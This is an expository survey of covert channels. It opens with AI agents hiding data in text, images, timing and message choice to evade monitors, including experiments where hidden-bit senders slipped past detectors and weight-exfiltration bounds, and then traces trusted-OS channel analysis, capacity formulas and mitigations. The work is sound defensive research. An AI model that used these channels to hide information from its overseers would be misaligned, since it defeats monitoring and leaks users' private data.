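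| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, blocks of encoded text (four encoders) | Everything | Nothing |
| Timing of messages | Not reported | Nothing |
| Fine colour detail in an image | Nothing | Nothing |
| Order of images in a batch | Nothing, if the host system re-sorts them | Nothing, if the host system re-sorts them |
| Average brightness of an image | Up to 3 bits per image | Up to 3 bits per image |
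| Inaudible or very faint sounds (two encoders) | Nothing | Nothing |

The monitor could limit the hidden data carried by an image's average brightness but not eliminate it, because giving every image the same brightness would make dark and bright charts equally grey. The monitor instead rounded the average to one of eight levels, which allowed at most three bits per image. An encoder that needed only one bit per image still worked.

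The zeros for text depend heavily on the settings. By default, the monitor flagged all four encoders in the table's second row but let their data through, because the filters that would stop it can also damage legitimate messages, such as long blocks of code. Metere reports that the default settings reduced text leakage by 60.2% on average across eleven channels, although the paper's table lists only ten.

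Metere also concedes that coarser changes to an image's colours would survive the default filter, and that an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. The benchmark did not cover rephrasing by a second language model, because the rephrased text varies between runs and producing it requires a live model. Metere expects rephrasing to be the strongest text filter, but no measurement supports this.

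The image results may overstate the danger from a chat assistant. Metere assumes that the attacker controls every byte of an unsigned image. A model that only sends a text description to an image generator probably has much less control over fine detail.

### Measuring how much the decoder recovered

Metere measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another on average. If X is the hidden bit and Y is the bit the decoder reports, their mutual information is

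I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X is x and Y is y, p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities, and the sum covers every combination of values. If the decoder is guessing, X and Y are independent and p(x,y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm and the total are zero. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the decoder always gets it right, the two matching pairs each have probability one half, while p(x) p(y) is one quarter. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the total is one bit.

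A real test has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of trials. Even a decoder that guesses at random will rarely match the hidden bits in exactly the expected proportions. The formula counts any chance mismatch as information, so the estimate tends to be too high. The Miller-Madow correction subtracts the approximate size of this error:

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

N is the number of observations, and r and c are the numbers of different values that X and Y take. When X and Y are single bits, the correction is about 0.007 bits for 100 observations and 0.0007 bits for 1,000. Metere sets negative estimates to zero. If the filter makes the decoder output the same value every time, c is 1, so the correction and the estimate are both exactly zero.

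### Why zero is not an upper limit

The correction accounts for chance, but not for the choice of encoder and decoder. Each zero shows that one decoder recovered nothing from one encoder's output. Another encoder might use a property that the filters don't change, and a better decoder might find information in the same output. The score is therefore a lower bound on how much information someone could send. Metere claims zero only for the tested encoders and invites others to add more.

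An experiment by Pandey and colleagues shows that a test using a single decoder can miss information a model discloses openly. They had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read made-up incident reports and send each to one of 16 destinations with a short message. They told the model not to disclose certain administrative details. A decoder that tried to extract one of these details, a single private bit, from the ordinary messages was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Yet 18.8% of the messages openly stated at least one administrative detail.

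Monitoring the messages for anything unusual did not work well either. The researchers built a sender that deliberately hid the private bit and a receiver that recovered it in all 8,192 test rounds. This sender chose the correct destination 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender. Monitors that examined the messages' structure, characters or predictability could hardly tell the two senders apart.

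A monitor that knew how the sender worked did much better. Given a batch of 16 messages from an honest sender and another from a dishonest one, it ranked the dishonest batch as more suspicious about 97% of the time. With a different dishonest sender, this fell to 54%, while a receiver still recovered the bit in 97.7% of rounds. Pandey and colleagues prove that more data would not always help. Messages can match the expected statistics exactly and still reveal private information undetected, because the monitor does not know which private record lies behind each message.

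An upper limit on hidden data has to cover encoders that haven't been invented yet. Rinberg and colleagues derive such a limit for a different threat, in which an attacker controls the server that runs a model and hides the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) in its answers. A trusted server reruns each prompt with the same random choices and compares the tokens. The attacker can then safely hide data only in small differences that normal variation between computers could also produce. For one 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the capacity to less than 0.5% of the original, making the theft more than 200 times slower.

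This method would not stop a leak caused by prompt injection. The revealing words would come from the model itself, so a faithful rerun of the same prompt would produce them again.

The DNS leak from ChatGPT's sandbox showed that a slow channel can be enough if the secret is small. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that some attacks sending a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a thousand tokens carry 30 bits, which is a tiny fraction of a model's weights but enough to identify one item in a list of a billion.

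### Limiting the possible answers

A designer can set a firm limit by restricting what the agent may send. If the agent can reply to an outsider only by choosing one of k fixed answers, the content of each reply can carry at most log₂ k bits, the same formula as for an agent that chooses among prepared web addresses. With eight answers, the limit is three bits, which is as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions could reveal.

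No encoder can exceed this limit, because the recipient can receive only k different messages. Software outside the model has to enforce the list and always send exactly the same text for a given answer. Otherwise, differences in spacing or spelling would create extra messages.

Pandey and colleagues tested such a restriction on their routing task. Software read the destination from each message and replaced the message with one of 17 fixed texts, one for each of the 16 destinations and one for a rejection. Each message could therefore carry at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits. The replacement changed none of the receiver's decisions in 57,344 comparisons, but it reduced the decoder's accuracy in recovering the hidden bit from 100% to 49.95%.

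Most of those 4.1 bits encode the destination, which the recipient is entitled to know. The researchers prove a much tighter limit on what the messages can reveal about the private bit, which was equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each destination. The limit, in bits per message, is twice the share of reports sent to the wrong place. That share was 1.4%, so the limit was 0.028 bits. To leak more, the sender would have to make more mistakes, which someone might notice.

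The log₂ k limit covers only the content of each answer, not when it arrives. Silence can also carry information, so an agent that can send one of eight answers or nothing has nine options, or about 3.17 bits per opportunity. To limit these signals, the designer also has to control when messages leave and how many the agent can send.

Metere's *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tool calls. If software allows only the *n* capabilities on a declared list, each call has *n* + 1 possible outcomes, one for each capability and one for refusal. This counts only the choice of capability. Any free text in the call, such as the body of an email, can carry far more data.

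Fixed answers don't suit many tasks people give an agent, such as writing letters and reports. *L3M* (2026) proposes metering free text instead. Software losslessly compresses each outgoing message and treats the compressed length as the most information the message could contain. Stock phrases add little to this length, while unfamiliar text adds more. The limit holds even if the defender doesn't know how an attacker hides data, but only if every message is metered. Ordinary writing also contains plenty of new information, so legitimate work could quickly use up a strict budget.

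### Templates, padding and rate limits in AgenticOS

*AgenticOS*, the operating system proposed in June 2026, combines limits on content with controls on size and timing. For sensitive tasks, the agent's output would have to follow a template or use values from a fixed list. A gateway would send output in fixed-size blocks and fill unused space with random data to hide small differences in length. The system would also group outgoing requests into fixed time windows and limit how many the agent could make.

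These measures would still leave some signals. Padding hides the exact length of a message but not the number of blocks. Time windows hide short delays, but an agent may still be able to choose which window a request falls into. Metere found that a similar measure, rounding the times when messages were sent, left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a constant pace reduced the measured leak to zero, but it makes users wait longer, so the monitor does not do it by default.

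*AgenticOS* presents a "conceptual architecture" and reports no measurements. It does not specify how slow the remaining channels would have to be, or estimate how much the controls would slow an agent's ordinary work.

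## How trusted operating systems were searched for covert channels

A designer can limit only the channels that someone has found. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense made a search for covert channels a condition of its higher security ratings, and researchers developed systematic ways to search. These methods replaced guesswork with procedures that other people could check, though they did not settle Lampson's doubt that a rigorous search could find every channel.

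### What the security ratings required

The TCSEC graded systems in four divisions, from D (the lowest) to A, and split some of them into numbered classes. A class B1 system had to enforce a mandatory policy, but its developer did not have to look for covert channels. Developers had to search for them from class B2 up, and the requirements were stricter in B3 and A1.

| Class | Channels to search for | Other requirements |
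|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | Measure or estimate the highest bandwidth of each channel, and be able to record events that could be part of a leak |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | As for B2 |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels | As for B3, but with formal (mathematical) methods of analysis and a justification for each channel left in place |

The standard required a "thorough search" without prescribing a method. In its 1993 handbook, the National Computer Security Center ruled out ad hoc, undocumented searches that evaluators could not repeat on test cases they chose. For B3 systems, it advised developers to consider every independent source of timing in the machine, including input and output processors. It did not ask anyone to look for channels that only administrators could use, because administrators have easier ways to disclose secrets.

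### What analysts looked for and where

According to the handbook, analysts should find every variable inside the TCB that could carry a signal, along with every operation that can alter or view it. A variable is harmless unless programs can both alter and view it. A secondary goal is to find the places in the code where a developer could add delays or noise to slow a leak, or record that one was happening.

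The result depended heavily on what the analysts had to read.

| Material | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reference manuals | Every finished system has them | They omit the internal workings, and they arrive too late for easy changes to the design |
| Design specifications | Analysts can catch a channel before programmers build it | The finished code contains variables that the specification omits |
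| Source code | Analysts can potentially find every storage channel except those in the hardware | The work is slow and needs scarce specialists |

The developers of Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure operating system, compared its code with its formal specification thoroughly, though informally. A significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the specification. This code handled tasks such as performance monitoring, auditing and debugging. Developers considered it irrelevant to the security policy, but it could still contain a variable that one program altered and another viewed.

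The TCSEC did not require a source code search for class B2, but the National Computer Security Center recommended one because it doubted that searching informal descriptions alone could be thorough.

### Tracing flows through each statement

Syntactic flow analysis, the most mechanical method, treats every statement in a program or formal specification as a possible flow of information. It has four steps.

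1. **Find the flows in each statement.** The statement *a := b* copies the value of *b* into *a*, so information flows from *b* to *a*. A flow can also occur without copying. Suppose a program sets *w* to *b* if *v* equals *k*, and to *c* otherwise. Someone who sees *w* may be able to work out whether *v* equalled *k*, so information flows from *v* to *w*.
2. **Turn each flow into a formula.** The policy allows information to flow from *x* to *y* only if the security level of *y* is at least as high as that of *x*. For *a := b*, the formula is level(*a*) ≥ level(*b*).
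3. **Combine the formulas along each path through an operation and try to prove them.** Analysts usually gave this job to a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs.
4. **Examine each failure by hand.** A formula that the prover cannot prove may point to a covert channel or to nothing at all.

For example, suppose an operation copies a secret value into a temporary variable and then copies that variable into an unclassified output. The formulas require the temporary variable's level to be at least as high as the secret's, and the output's level to be at least as high as the temporary variable's. No level for the temporary variable satisfies both, so the proof correctly fails.

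Software can do most of this, one operation at a time, and the method finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text it covers. However, it also raises false alarms, because its formulas need a fixed security level for every variable. Covert channels tend to run through variables that people don't usually think of as data, such as a lock or a status field, and the level of such a variable can change with the program using it.

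The National Computer Security Center illustrates the problem using message queues in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix that IBM developed for evaluation at class B2 (Shieh, 1999, *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*). One operation stored a setting from the calling program in a queue's record and could return a value that depended on the record. The formulas therefore showed a way for one program to signal to another, but they left out the conditions under which this could happen. The code checked the caller's permissions before it altered the record and before it revealed anything about it, and these checks blocked every illegal flow.

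In the SCOMP analysis, 68 formulas could not be proved, but only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels, so about four in five alarms were false. A similar tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program written in Ina Jo, a formal specification language, and all but one were false. The SCOMP figure is a better guide to practical work because it comes from a real operating system. In both cases, people had to sort the results by hand.

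Researchers working on Secure Xenix reduced the false alarms by applying the security rules only after they had traced how programs could alter and view each variable in the code, including indirectly. By then, they could tell a variable's security level from the surrounding objects. The analysis also showed them where to put audit code and delays. Doing it by hand took two programmer-years.

A tool described in 1990 automated much of this by comparing the flows with the access rules in the system's code. Part of the tool might have to change for each new system, because each one implements its policy differently. A person still had to decide which of the remaining paths a program could really use, but this was a much smaller job because there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer possible channels than flows.

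### Building a shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) proposed that analysts draw a table of everything programs share and everything programs can do to it. This method does not need a security level for every variable. Analysts can fill in the table from an English description, a formal specification, source code, or a mixture of these if parts of the system are at different stages.

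A resource is shared if more than one process can read or modify it. Analysts list its attributes separately, because one process may be able to see only whether a file is locked while another sees only its size. For each attribute, they mark an operation with R if it reads the attribute and M if it modifies it. In an English description of an operation, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate a read, while "set" and "replace" indicate a modification.

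As a small example, suppose an operating system keeps a single table of open files for all its programs, with a fixed number of entries. Four operations affect it:

- **Open** takes a free entry, or fails if there is none. It also switches a warning on or off, depending on whether it found the table full.
- **Close** gives up an entry that the same program opened.
- **Fork** starts a copy of a running program. The two copies share their open files, so it adds one to a usage count in each of those entries.
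- **Status** displays the warning.

| Shared variable | Open | Close | Fork | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File table | R, M | R, M | R, M | R (indirect) |
| Warning | M | | | R |

Status reads the warning, which Open sets according to what it finds in the file table. A program that calls Status can therefore learn something about the table, even though Status never reads it directly, so the analyst gives Status an R for the table. In general, for each R an operation has, the analyst finds the operations that modify the same variable and gives the first operation an R for everything they read. The analyst repeats this until no new Rs appear, which here happens after one addition.

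In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of active users. A second operation that reads only this record is indirectly connected to the passwords. The connection may be harmless, but the analyst has to check it.

Next, the analyst looks at each variable that has both an R and an M. For the file table, the analyst assumes that a high-level program changes the table and a low-level program tries to detect the change. Each way of reading the table gets one of Kemmerer's labels.

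| Operation the low-level program uses | What it can learn | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Whether the table is full | Potential channel |
| Status | Whether the table was full at the last Open | Potential channel |
| Close | Only something about an entry it opened itself | Same process |
| Fork | Nothing, because Fork does not report the usage count | No useful information |

Kemmerer's remaining label, "legal", applies when the policy already lets the two programs communicate. The channel in this example would be legal if the low-level program changed the table and the high-level program read it, since a typical mandatory policy lets information flow upwards.

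Finally, the analyst looks for a way to use each potential channel. The table shows whether the sender can change a variable and the receiver can detect the change. The sender and receiver also need a way to start communicating and keep their actions in order, which the table doesn't show. Kemmerer wrote that this step takes "imagination and insight".

### What the matrix found and missed

Kemmerer tried the method on a simple imaginary system in which processes could read, write, open, close, lock and unlock files, and check whether a file was open or locked. His summary has 28 labelled entries, of which only four are potential channels. The attributes involved in these four are whether a file is locked and which processes have it open for reading. For example, a process cannot lock a file for writing while another has it open for reading, so a failed attempt reveals that the other process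 has the file open.

The English description could not reveal every channel. It placed no limit on how many processes could have a file open, but real code might. The list of those processes could then fill up and cause an error, as the file table does in the earlier example, and the error would create a new channel. Kemmerer therefore recommended extending the matrix as the design became more detailed and checking it again against the code.

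He and his colleagues also applied the method to a secure front end, a machine that connected other computers to a network. They found several storage and timing channels, and the developers redesigned the product to block or slow them. He did not publish the details because the design was proprietary, so outsiders could not check how complete the search was. He wrote that the method could increase analysts' confidence that they had found every channel, but could not guarantee that they had.

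The matrix avoids a major source of false alarms because it does not require analysts to assign a security level to each internal variable. But analysts cannot use it to prove that a single operation is safe by itself, so new features are harder to check as programmers add them. They may also have to examine some potential channels that flow analysis would rule out automatically. In 1993, no tool could build the matrix from source code, so analysts had to build it by hand. This was by far the slowest part of the work, and they made mistakes.

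Timing channels were even harder to find. To cover the timing channel between programs that share a processor, Kemmerer added the system clock to the matrix as a shared attribute, along with an operation that lets a process give up the processor early. The National Computer Security Center agreed that the matrix applied to timing channels in principle, but thought it offered no specific help in finding them.

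The Center also compared a matrix based on the Xenix reference manuals with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code, for three variables in the file system. The matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for the variable that records a file's mode, and about a third for the file table. For the operations that the matrix linked to these variables, the source code analysis added reads or modifications to more than half of the entries.

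Three variables on one system are a small sample, and the Center noted that other manuals might give different results. But the missing operations included common ones, such as starting a new program and ending a running one. Their descriptions give a reader little reason to think about the file table. A table built from documentation can look complete and still leave out much of what the software does.

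### Proving that one program cannot affect another

Flow analysis starts with everything that might happen and then rules out the harmless cases. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) thought this left analysts with many cases that could never occur, and they started instead with what must not happen. By their definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

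The definition treats the TCB as a machine that receives inputs from users, changes its internal state and returns outputs. In the National Computer Security Center's notation, process X does not interfere with process Y if

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

for every possible *w*. Here *w* is a sequence of inputs that starts from the machine's initial state and ends with an input from Y. Y(w) is the output that Y receives in reply to that last input. The expression *w/X* means the same sequence with every input from X deleted. If the equation always holds, Y gets the same replies whether or not X has done anything, so X cannot send Y any information.

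The file table fails this test. Suppose the table has one free entry. In the sequence *w*, a high-level program opens a file, then a low-level program tries to open one and gets an error because the table is full. If we delete the high-level program's input from *w*, the low-level program's request succeeds. The two outputs differ, so the high-level program interferes with the low-level one. If the system gave each level its own table, the request would have the same result in both cases.

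An example from Goguen and Meseguer shows how strict the requirement is. Suppose a file does not exist at the start, and the policy forbids the commands that create, change or delete it from affecting a certain user. The machine must then always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone has created it, because an accurate error message would violate the policy.

The definition covers whole histories because an input can affect outputs later. A machine might store an input from X and reveal it only after Y has made several more requests, so checking only Y's next output would miss it.

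Nobody can test every possible history, but the unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984, lets analysts check single steps instead. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if Y gets the same output from the same input in both, and the states that follow any further input are also equivalent for Y. The theorem states that X does not interfere with Y if and only if every input from X leaves the machine in a state equivalent, for Y, to the one before.

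To apply this, analysts label each variable in the machine's state with a security level. Y can see the variables at or below its own level, and the others are in what the National Computer Security Center calls its "blind spot". The analysts then have to prove that

- the outputs Y receives depend only on variables that Y can see;
- an input from a higher-level process cannot change those variables; and
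- variables in the blind spot cannot affect the ones that Y can see.

The shared file table fails whether it is labeled low or high. If it is labeled low, a high-level program that opens a file changes a variable the low-level program can see, which breaks the second condition. If it is labeled high, the low-level program's error message depends on a variable that program should not be able to see, which breaks the first. The failed proof therefore shows which variable carries the signal and which operations use it.

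### How far noninterference could replace the other methods

A successful noninterference proof is stronger evidence than a matrix with no suspicious entries, because an analyst filling in a matrix may miss a way to use a channel, while the proof covers every sequence of inputs in the model. Noninterference proofs also avoid the false alarms of flow analysis.

But the proof covers only what the model includes. Goguen and Meseguer's basic machine has no clock, so the definition doesn't cover signals sent through the length of a delay unless the analyst adds time to the outputs. They also left out secrets that a user could infer from permitted information.

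The method also needs a formal specification or source code, so the National Computer Security Center could recommend it only for classes B2 and B3. A big TCB was probably too large to analyse by hand, and the tools available in 1993 could not handle one either. The Center called the method "optimistic" because its aim is to prove that no interference exists. This approach was better suited to trusted processes that developers had already isolated from one another than to the core of an operating system, where many programs share many variables.

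Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied noninterference and the shared resource matrix to one high-level design, Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. They compared the two methods' strengths and weaknesses and drew up criteria for an ideal tool, which suggests that neither method fully met their needs. They also found that a real operating system did not quite achieve noninterference, and had to deal with this. Analysts later used noninterference to find covert channels in the system's successor, LOCK.

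Noninterference lasted longer as a definition of security than as a method for searching large systems. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer developed it, considers it one of the most influential theories in computer security and says it gave military policies with several security levels a formal basis.

### Potential channels and real ones

Searching specifications or code produces a list of potential channels. A channel is real only if programs can use it to send information while the system is running. The handbook and Shieh describe several reasons a potential channel may not work.

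The sender may be able to change a variable only in a way that the receiver cannot detect. Fork, for example, modifies the file table by raising a usage count, but the receiver can detect only whether entries are free, and Fork does not take one. In their tables for Xenix, the National Computer Security Center and Shieh use capital letters for operations that can send or receive a signal and small letters for those that only appear to. Analysts can also list the usage count as a separate variable, so that Fork no longer appears to alter the part of the table that the receiver can detect.

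Shared code can cause a similar mistake. In Unix, the operations for reading and writing a file both call the same internal function, which has one branch for reads and another for writes. A tool that examines the function by itself finds the flows in both branches. But a read never runs the write branch, so some of these flows do not apply to reads.

Other channels work only under certain conditions. For example, the operation that creates a file reduces the number of free file records only if the file does not already exist. An analyst who tested the operation only on an existing file would see no change and might wrongly dismiss the channel.

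Too many false alarms waste the analysts' time, but if analysts dismiss a channel because they cannot think of a way to use it, someone more inventive may still find one. Shieh adds that an automated search of the code can only identify potential channels. To detect that someone is using one, the system has to record changes to the variable as it runs.

The real channels in Xenix fell into two groups. In a resource-exhaustion channel, the sender uses up something limited, such as the entries in the file table, and the receiver detects the shortage by requesting some. In an event-count channel, the sender changes a number without exhausting anything, and the receiver reads or infers the number. One such number was the count of free disk blocks. Another was the process identifier, which Xenix assigned in sequence, so a gap showed that other processes had started in between. An event count can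 take many values, so it may carry more than one bit at a time.

### Channels that a new design could not remove

After finding a real channel, analysts had to ask whether changing the system's specification could eliminate it. The National Computer Security Center distinguished three cases.

| Type | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | In any operating system that shares the hardware, however its designers apply the policy | Two programs that compete for the same processor |
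| Specific to one TCB | Only under one system's way of applying the policy, which has a good reason behind it | The Unix rule against removing a folder that contains files |
| Unjustifiable | Only under one system's way of applying the policy, with no good reason for it | A leak that the developer could remove without losing anything of value |

The Center proposed these categories partly to settle what developers of class B1 systems had to do. These developers could ignore fundamental channels, had to remove unjustifiable ones, and were to treat channels specific to their TCB as developers in the higher classes did. The categories also avoided the question of how to tell a covert channel from an ordinary mistake in enforcing the policy, which specialists had not resolved. In the Center's view, all covert channels are flaws in a sense, but some are unavoidable.

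Removing a channel of the second type usually has a drawback. If programs at different levels request and release memory from the same pool, one can signal to another by using more or less of it. A developer can close this channel by assigning the memory in advance or giving each level its own share. But some memory may then go unused while a program at another level runs short, which may slow the system.

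Fundamental channels can remain even after an expensive redesign. In a computer with several processors, programs that run at the same time compete for the connection to memory, and one can detect another's activity by timing its own requests. Giving each processor its own cache, a small store of recently used data, reduces this competition but does not end the leak, because the two programs can deliberately fill their caches and compete for main memory again. As long as programs at different security levels share the hardware, developers can only measure such a channel, slow it down and decide how much leakage to accept.

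## How leakage was measured, limited and tolerated

Once analysts had found a real channel, they had to estimate how fast it could leak information, because most decisions about the channel depended on this rate. Underestimating it could leave a dangerous channel open, while overestimating it could lead developers to slow the system more than necessary.

### Assuming ideal conditions for the leak

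The TCSEC called for each channel's maximum rate, so the National Computer Security Center told analysts to ignore anything that might slow a leak. They were to assume that the channel had no noise, that only the sender and receiver were running, and that synchronising them took no time.

In practice, other programs interfere with the shared variable and make both parties wait. Tsai and Gligor, who studied channels in Secure Xenix, calculated in 1988 that this could cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%. But developers cannot rely on this reduction, because interference depends on the type of system and how busy it is, and a workstation with one user may have very little. Analysts also cannot predict how long synchronisation will take, because the two parties choose their own method.

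Analysts then had to time the operations. About ten to forty operations could alter or view a typical Unix variable, and analysts had to base their estimate on the fastest ones that would work in a real leak. For example, enlarging a file is faster than shrinking it, but only shrinking it frees disk blocks. An analyst who timed enlarging instead of shrinking would overestimate how fast a channel based on free blocks could leak data.

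Each bit also requires the computer to switch between the sender and the receiver at least twice. Switching times vary, so the Center suggested measuring them many times, perhaps 100,000, and using the minimum.

### Counting the messages that fit into a given time

Millen published a way to calculate capacity in 1989, based on information theory. If a sender has time for any one of N different messages, its choice conveys log₂ N bits, just as a choice among a fixed list of answers does. Let N(t) be the number of messages that take exactly time t. The capacity C is the number of bits per unit of time as the messages become very long:

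C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t → ∞

If every bit takes the same time T, there are 2^(t/T) possible messages in time t, and the capacity is 1/T. But the time usually depends on the previous bit as well as the next one, because the sender only has to act when the variable needs to change.

The Center's example is the inode table in Secure Xenix. An inode records a file's details, and the table has a limited number of entries. The sender fills the table to signal a 1 or leaves an entry free to signal a 0. The receiver then tries to open a file and fails if the table is full. On an IBM PS/2 Model 80, opening a file took 12 milliseconds (ms), closing one took 0.2 ms, and each switch between programs took 3 ms.

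| Previous bit | Next bit | What happens, besides two switches | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (table full) | 1 | The receiver fails to open a file | a = 18.0 ms |
| 1 (table full) | 0 | The sender closes a file; the receiver opens one and closes it | b = 18.4 ms |
| 0 (entry free) | 1 | The sender opens a file; the receiver fails to open one | c = 30.0 ms |
| 0 (entry free) | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it | d = 18.2 ms |

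Let F(t) be the number of messages that take exactly t milliseconds if the table starts full, and E(t) the number if it starts with an entry free. Each message consists of a first bit followed by a shorter message, which starts from the state that the first bit left behind. Therefore

F(t) = F(t − a) + E(t − b)

E(t) = F(t − c) + E(t − d)

For long messages, both numbers grow by the same factor, x, every millisecond. Replacing F(t) and E(t) with constants multiplied by xᵗ, and then eliminating the constants, gives

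(1 − x⁻ᵃ)(1 − x⁻ᵈ) = x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾

With the times in the table, the largest solution is x ≈ 1.03356. The capacity is log₂ x bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second. This figure may be slightly too low, because the calculation allows 12 ms for a failed attempt to open a file, and the Center notes that failed attempts take less time than successful ones.

### A simpler estimate from average times

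Tsai and Gligor's formula uses averages instead:

B = m / (Ts + Tr + 2Tcs)

- B is the estimated rate.
- m is the number of bits per transmission, usually 1.
- Ts is the average time the sender takes to set the variable.
- Tr is the average time the receiver takes to read it and prepare for the next bit.
- Tcs is the time taken to switch from one program to the other.

The averages treat the four cases in the table as equally common. For the inode table, Ts is (0 + 0.2 + 12 + 0)/4 = 3.05 ms and Tr is (12 + 12.2 + 12 + 12.2)/4 = 12.1 ms. The two switches take 6 ms. Each bit therefore takes 21.15 ms on average, which gives 47.28 bits per second, very close to Millen's figure.

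In Secure Xenix, the two methods differed by at most 20% when a 0 and a 1 took similar times to send. They can differ much more after a developer has tried to slow the channel. If the system waits an extra second whenever an attempt to open a file fails, the average formula gives 1.9 bits per second, but Millen's method gives 4.2. The average formula assumes that half the bits are 1s, but a sender can avoid most of the delays by using a code in which 1s are rare.

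The National Computer Security Center preferred Millen's method because it always gives the maximum rate. It also makes analysts describe exactly how a leak would work, which helps prevent misunderstandings about what each measurement includes. The Center suggested the method for class A1, where the TCSEC required formal methods.

### Combined and short-lived channels

A sender can use several channels together. If it changes several variables before the receiver runs, the system switches between the two programs fewer times per bit. The Center called this serial aggregation and suggested estimating its effect by assuming zero switching time. In parallel aggregation, a single operation changes or reads several variables. Analysts could estimate the combined rate by adding the separate rates. The TCSEC did not require either calculation, but the Center recommended considering combined channels.

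Adding up the rates can give too high a figure. Shieh points out that the Unix operation for creating a file checks three variables in order and stops at the first problem. The receiver can therefore see only four results, a failure at one of the three checks or no failure at all. For N variables checked in this way, the capacity is

C = log₂(N + 1) / T

where T is the time for one complete transmission. With three variables, each transmission carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and adding up three separate channels would suggest 3.

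The sender may have to raise a counter by up to 2ⁿ − 1 to send n bits through it at once. Each extra bit roughly doubles this work, so beyond some point larger messages slow the channel down.

These calculations assume that a channel lasts indefinitely. Some channels transfer a fixed amount of data and then stop working, so a long-run rate does not describe them. The Center thought analysts should still consider such a channel if it could leak a lot of data.

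### Removing a channel

The National Computer Security Center described three ways to deal with a known channel: eliminate it, slow it down, or record its use to deter people from exploiting it.

Developers can eliminate a channel by ending the sharing behind it or removing the feature that causes it. This is sometimes easy. Unix System V lets programs communicate through named objects, and a developer can give each security level its own set of names without slowing the system much. Developers can also easily close the itemised bill channel on Lampson's list of leaks by setting the same fixed limits for everyone instead of charging for use.

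Closing covert channels would have taken much more computing resources on Multics. A recollection published by Multicians, a website about that system, describes a channel that was about as fast as email for short messages. It worked through page faults, which occur when a program needs data that is not in main memory. Closing it would have required extra record-keeping and reads from storage. Another channel worked through demand for the processor. To close it, Multics would have had to reserve processor time for programs at high security levels and leave that time unused when they did not need it.

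The Center suggested a compromise for computers with several processors. An administrator could switch on a mode in which only programs at the same security level ran at the same time. This would make the timing channels between processors harmless, but if every waiting program had a different level, all but one of the processors would be idle.

### Slowing a channel with delays

A developer who cannot remove a channel can slow it by adding delays to the operations it uses. This works best for channels in which the sender uses up a resource, because the system can delay only the requests that fail. Such failures are rare in normal use, so honest users hardly notice the delays. The Center recommended making the delays adjustable by administrators, since the same operating system may run on faster or slower hardware.

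Delays are less suitable for channels based on counters, because programs use the operations involved all the time. Making the values unpredictable is often better. For example, a Unix system that numbers new processes in order has a covert channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random can reduce this to almost nothing, with negligible overhead.

Other kinds of noise disrupt legitimate use more. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses a database that accepts an update only if every user holding a copy agrees. A high-level user can signal to a low-level one by voting against an update. The system can obscure the signal by making users reject updates at random, but this also blocks legitimate ones. With 15 users who each reject 10% of updates, an honest user needs about five attempts on average to get one accepted, and more than 200 if they each reject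 30%.

### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation designed the VAX security kernel for class A1. It ran on processors that shared one connection to memory, called a bus, and programs at different security levels could signal each other by competing for it. This timing channel could leak more than 1,000 bits per second.

Wei-Ming Hu of Digital developed fuzzy time in response. The receiver needs a clock to time its requests, so the kernel makes every available clock inaccurate. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains that the kernel holds back all events that a program could use as a clock, such as the arrival of data from a disk, and delivers them together at random intervals averaging 20 ms. The receiver can take only about 50 readings per second, and the sender does not know when each one starts.

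Fuzzy time used only 5–6% of processor time in Digital's tests. Hu reported that it reduced the leak to less than ten bits per second, but this figure came from programs that Digital's team wrote to exploit the channel. Gray points out that someone else might write a faster program, so the measured rate is only a lower bound on the capacity. He could not calculate the capacity because, even for a tenth of a second, he would have had to consider more than 10³⁰ possible input sequences.

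Trostle (1993) modelled a system with fuzzy time and the same 20 ms average, and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Digital may have tested a different channel, but the prediction is another reason not to treat ten bits per second as an upper limit for the whole system.

Programs that need accurate time, such as those controlling machinery, may not be able to use fuzzy time, which also makes each disk request wait for the next clock tick. Gray proposed leaving the clocks accurate and switching the bus at random between a secure and an insecure mode. The designer can calculate the channel's capacity for any share of secure time, and can close the channel by staying in secure mode.

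### The NRL Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed the Pump for a narrower problem. A mandatory policy lets a computer at a low security level send messages to one at a high level. The sender needs to know that each message has arrived, but a misbehaving program on the high-level computer can leak information by varying when it sends the acknowledgements.

Leaving out the acknowledgements closes the channel, but then messages can be lost without the sender knowing. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) also considered capping the rate of acknowledgements, which would slow traffic even when nobody was leaking anything.

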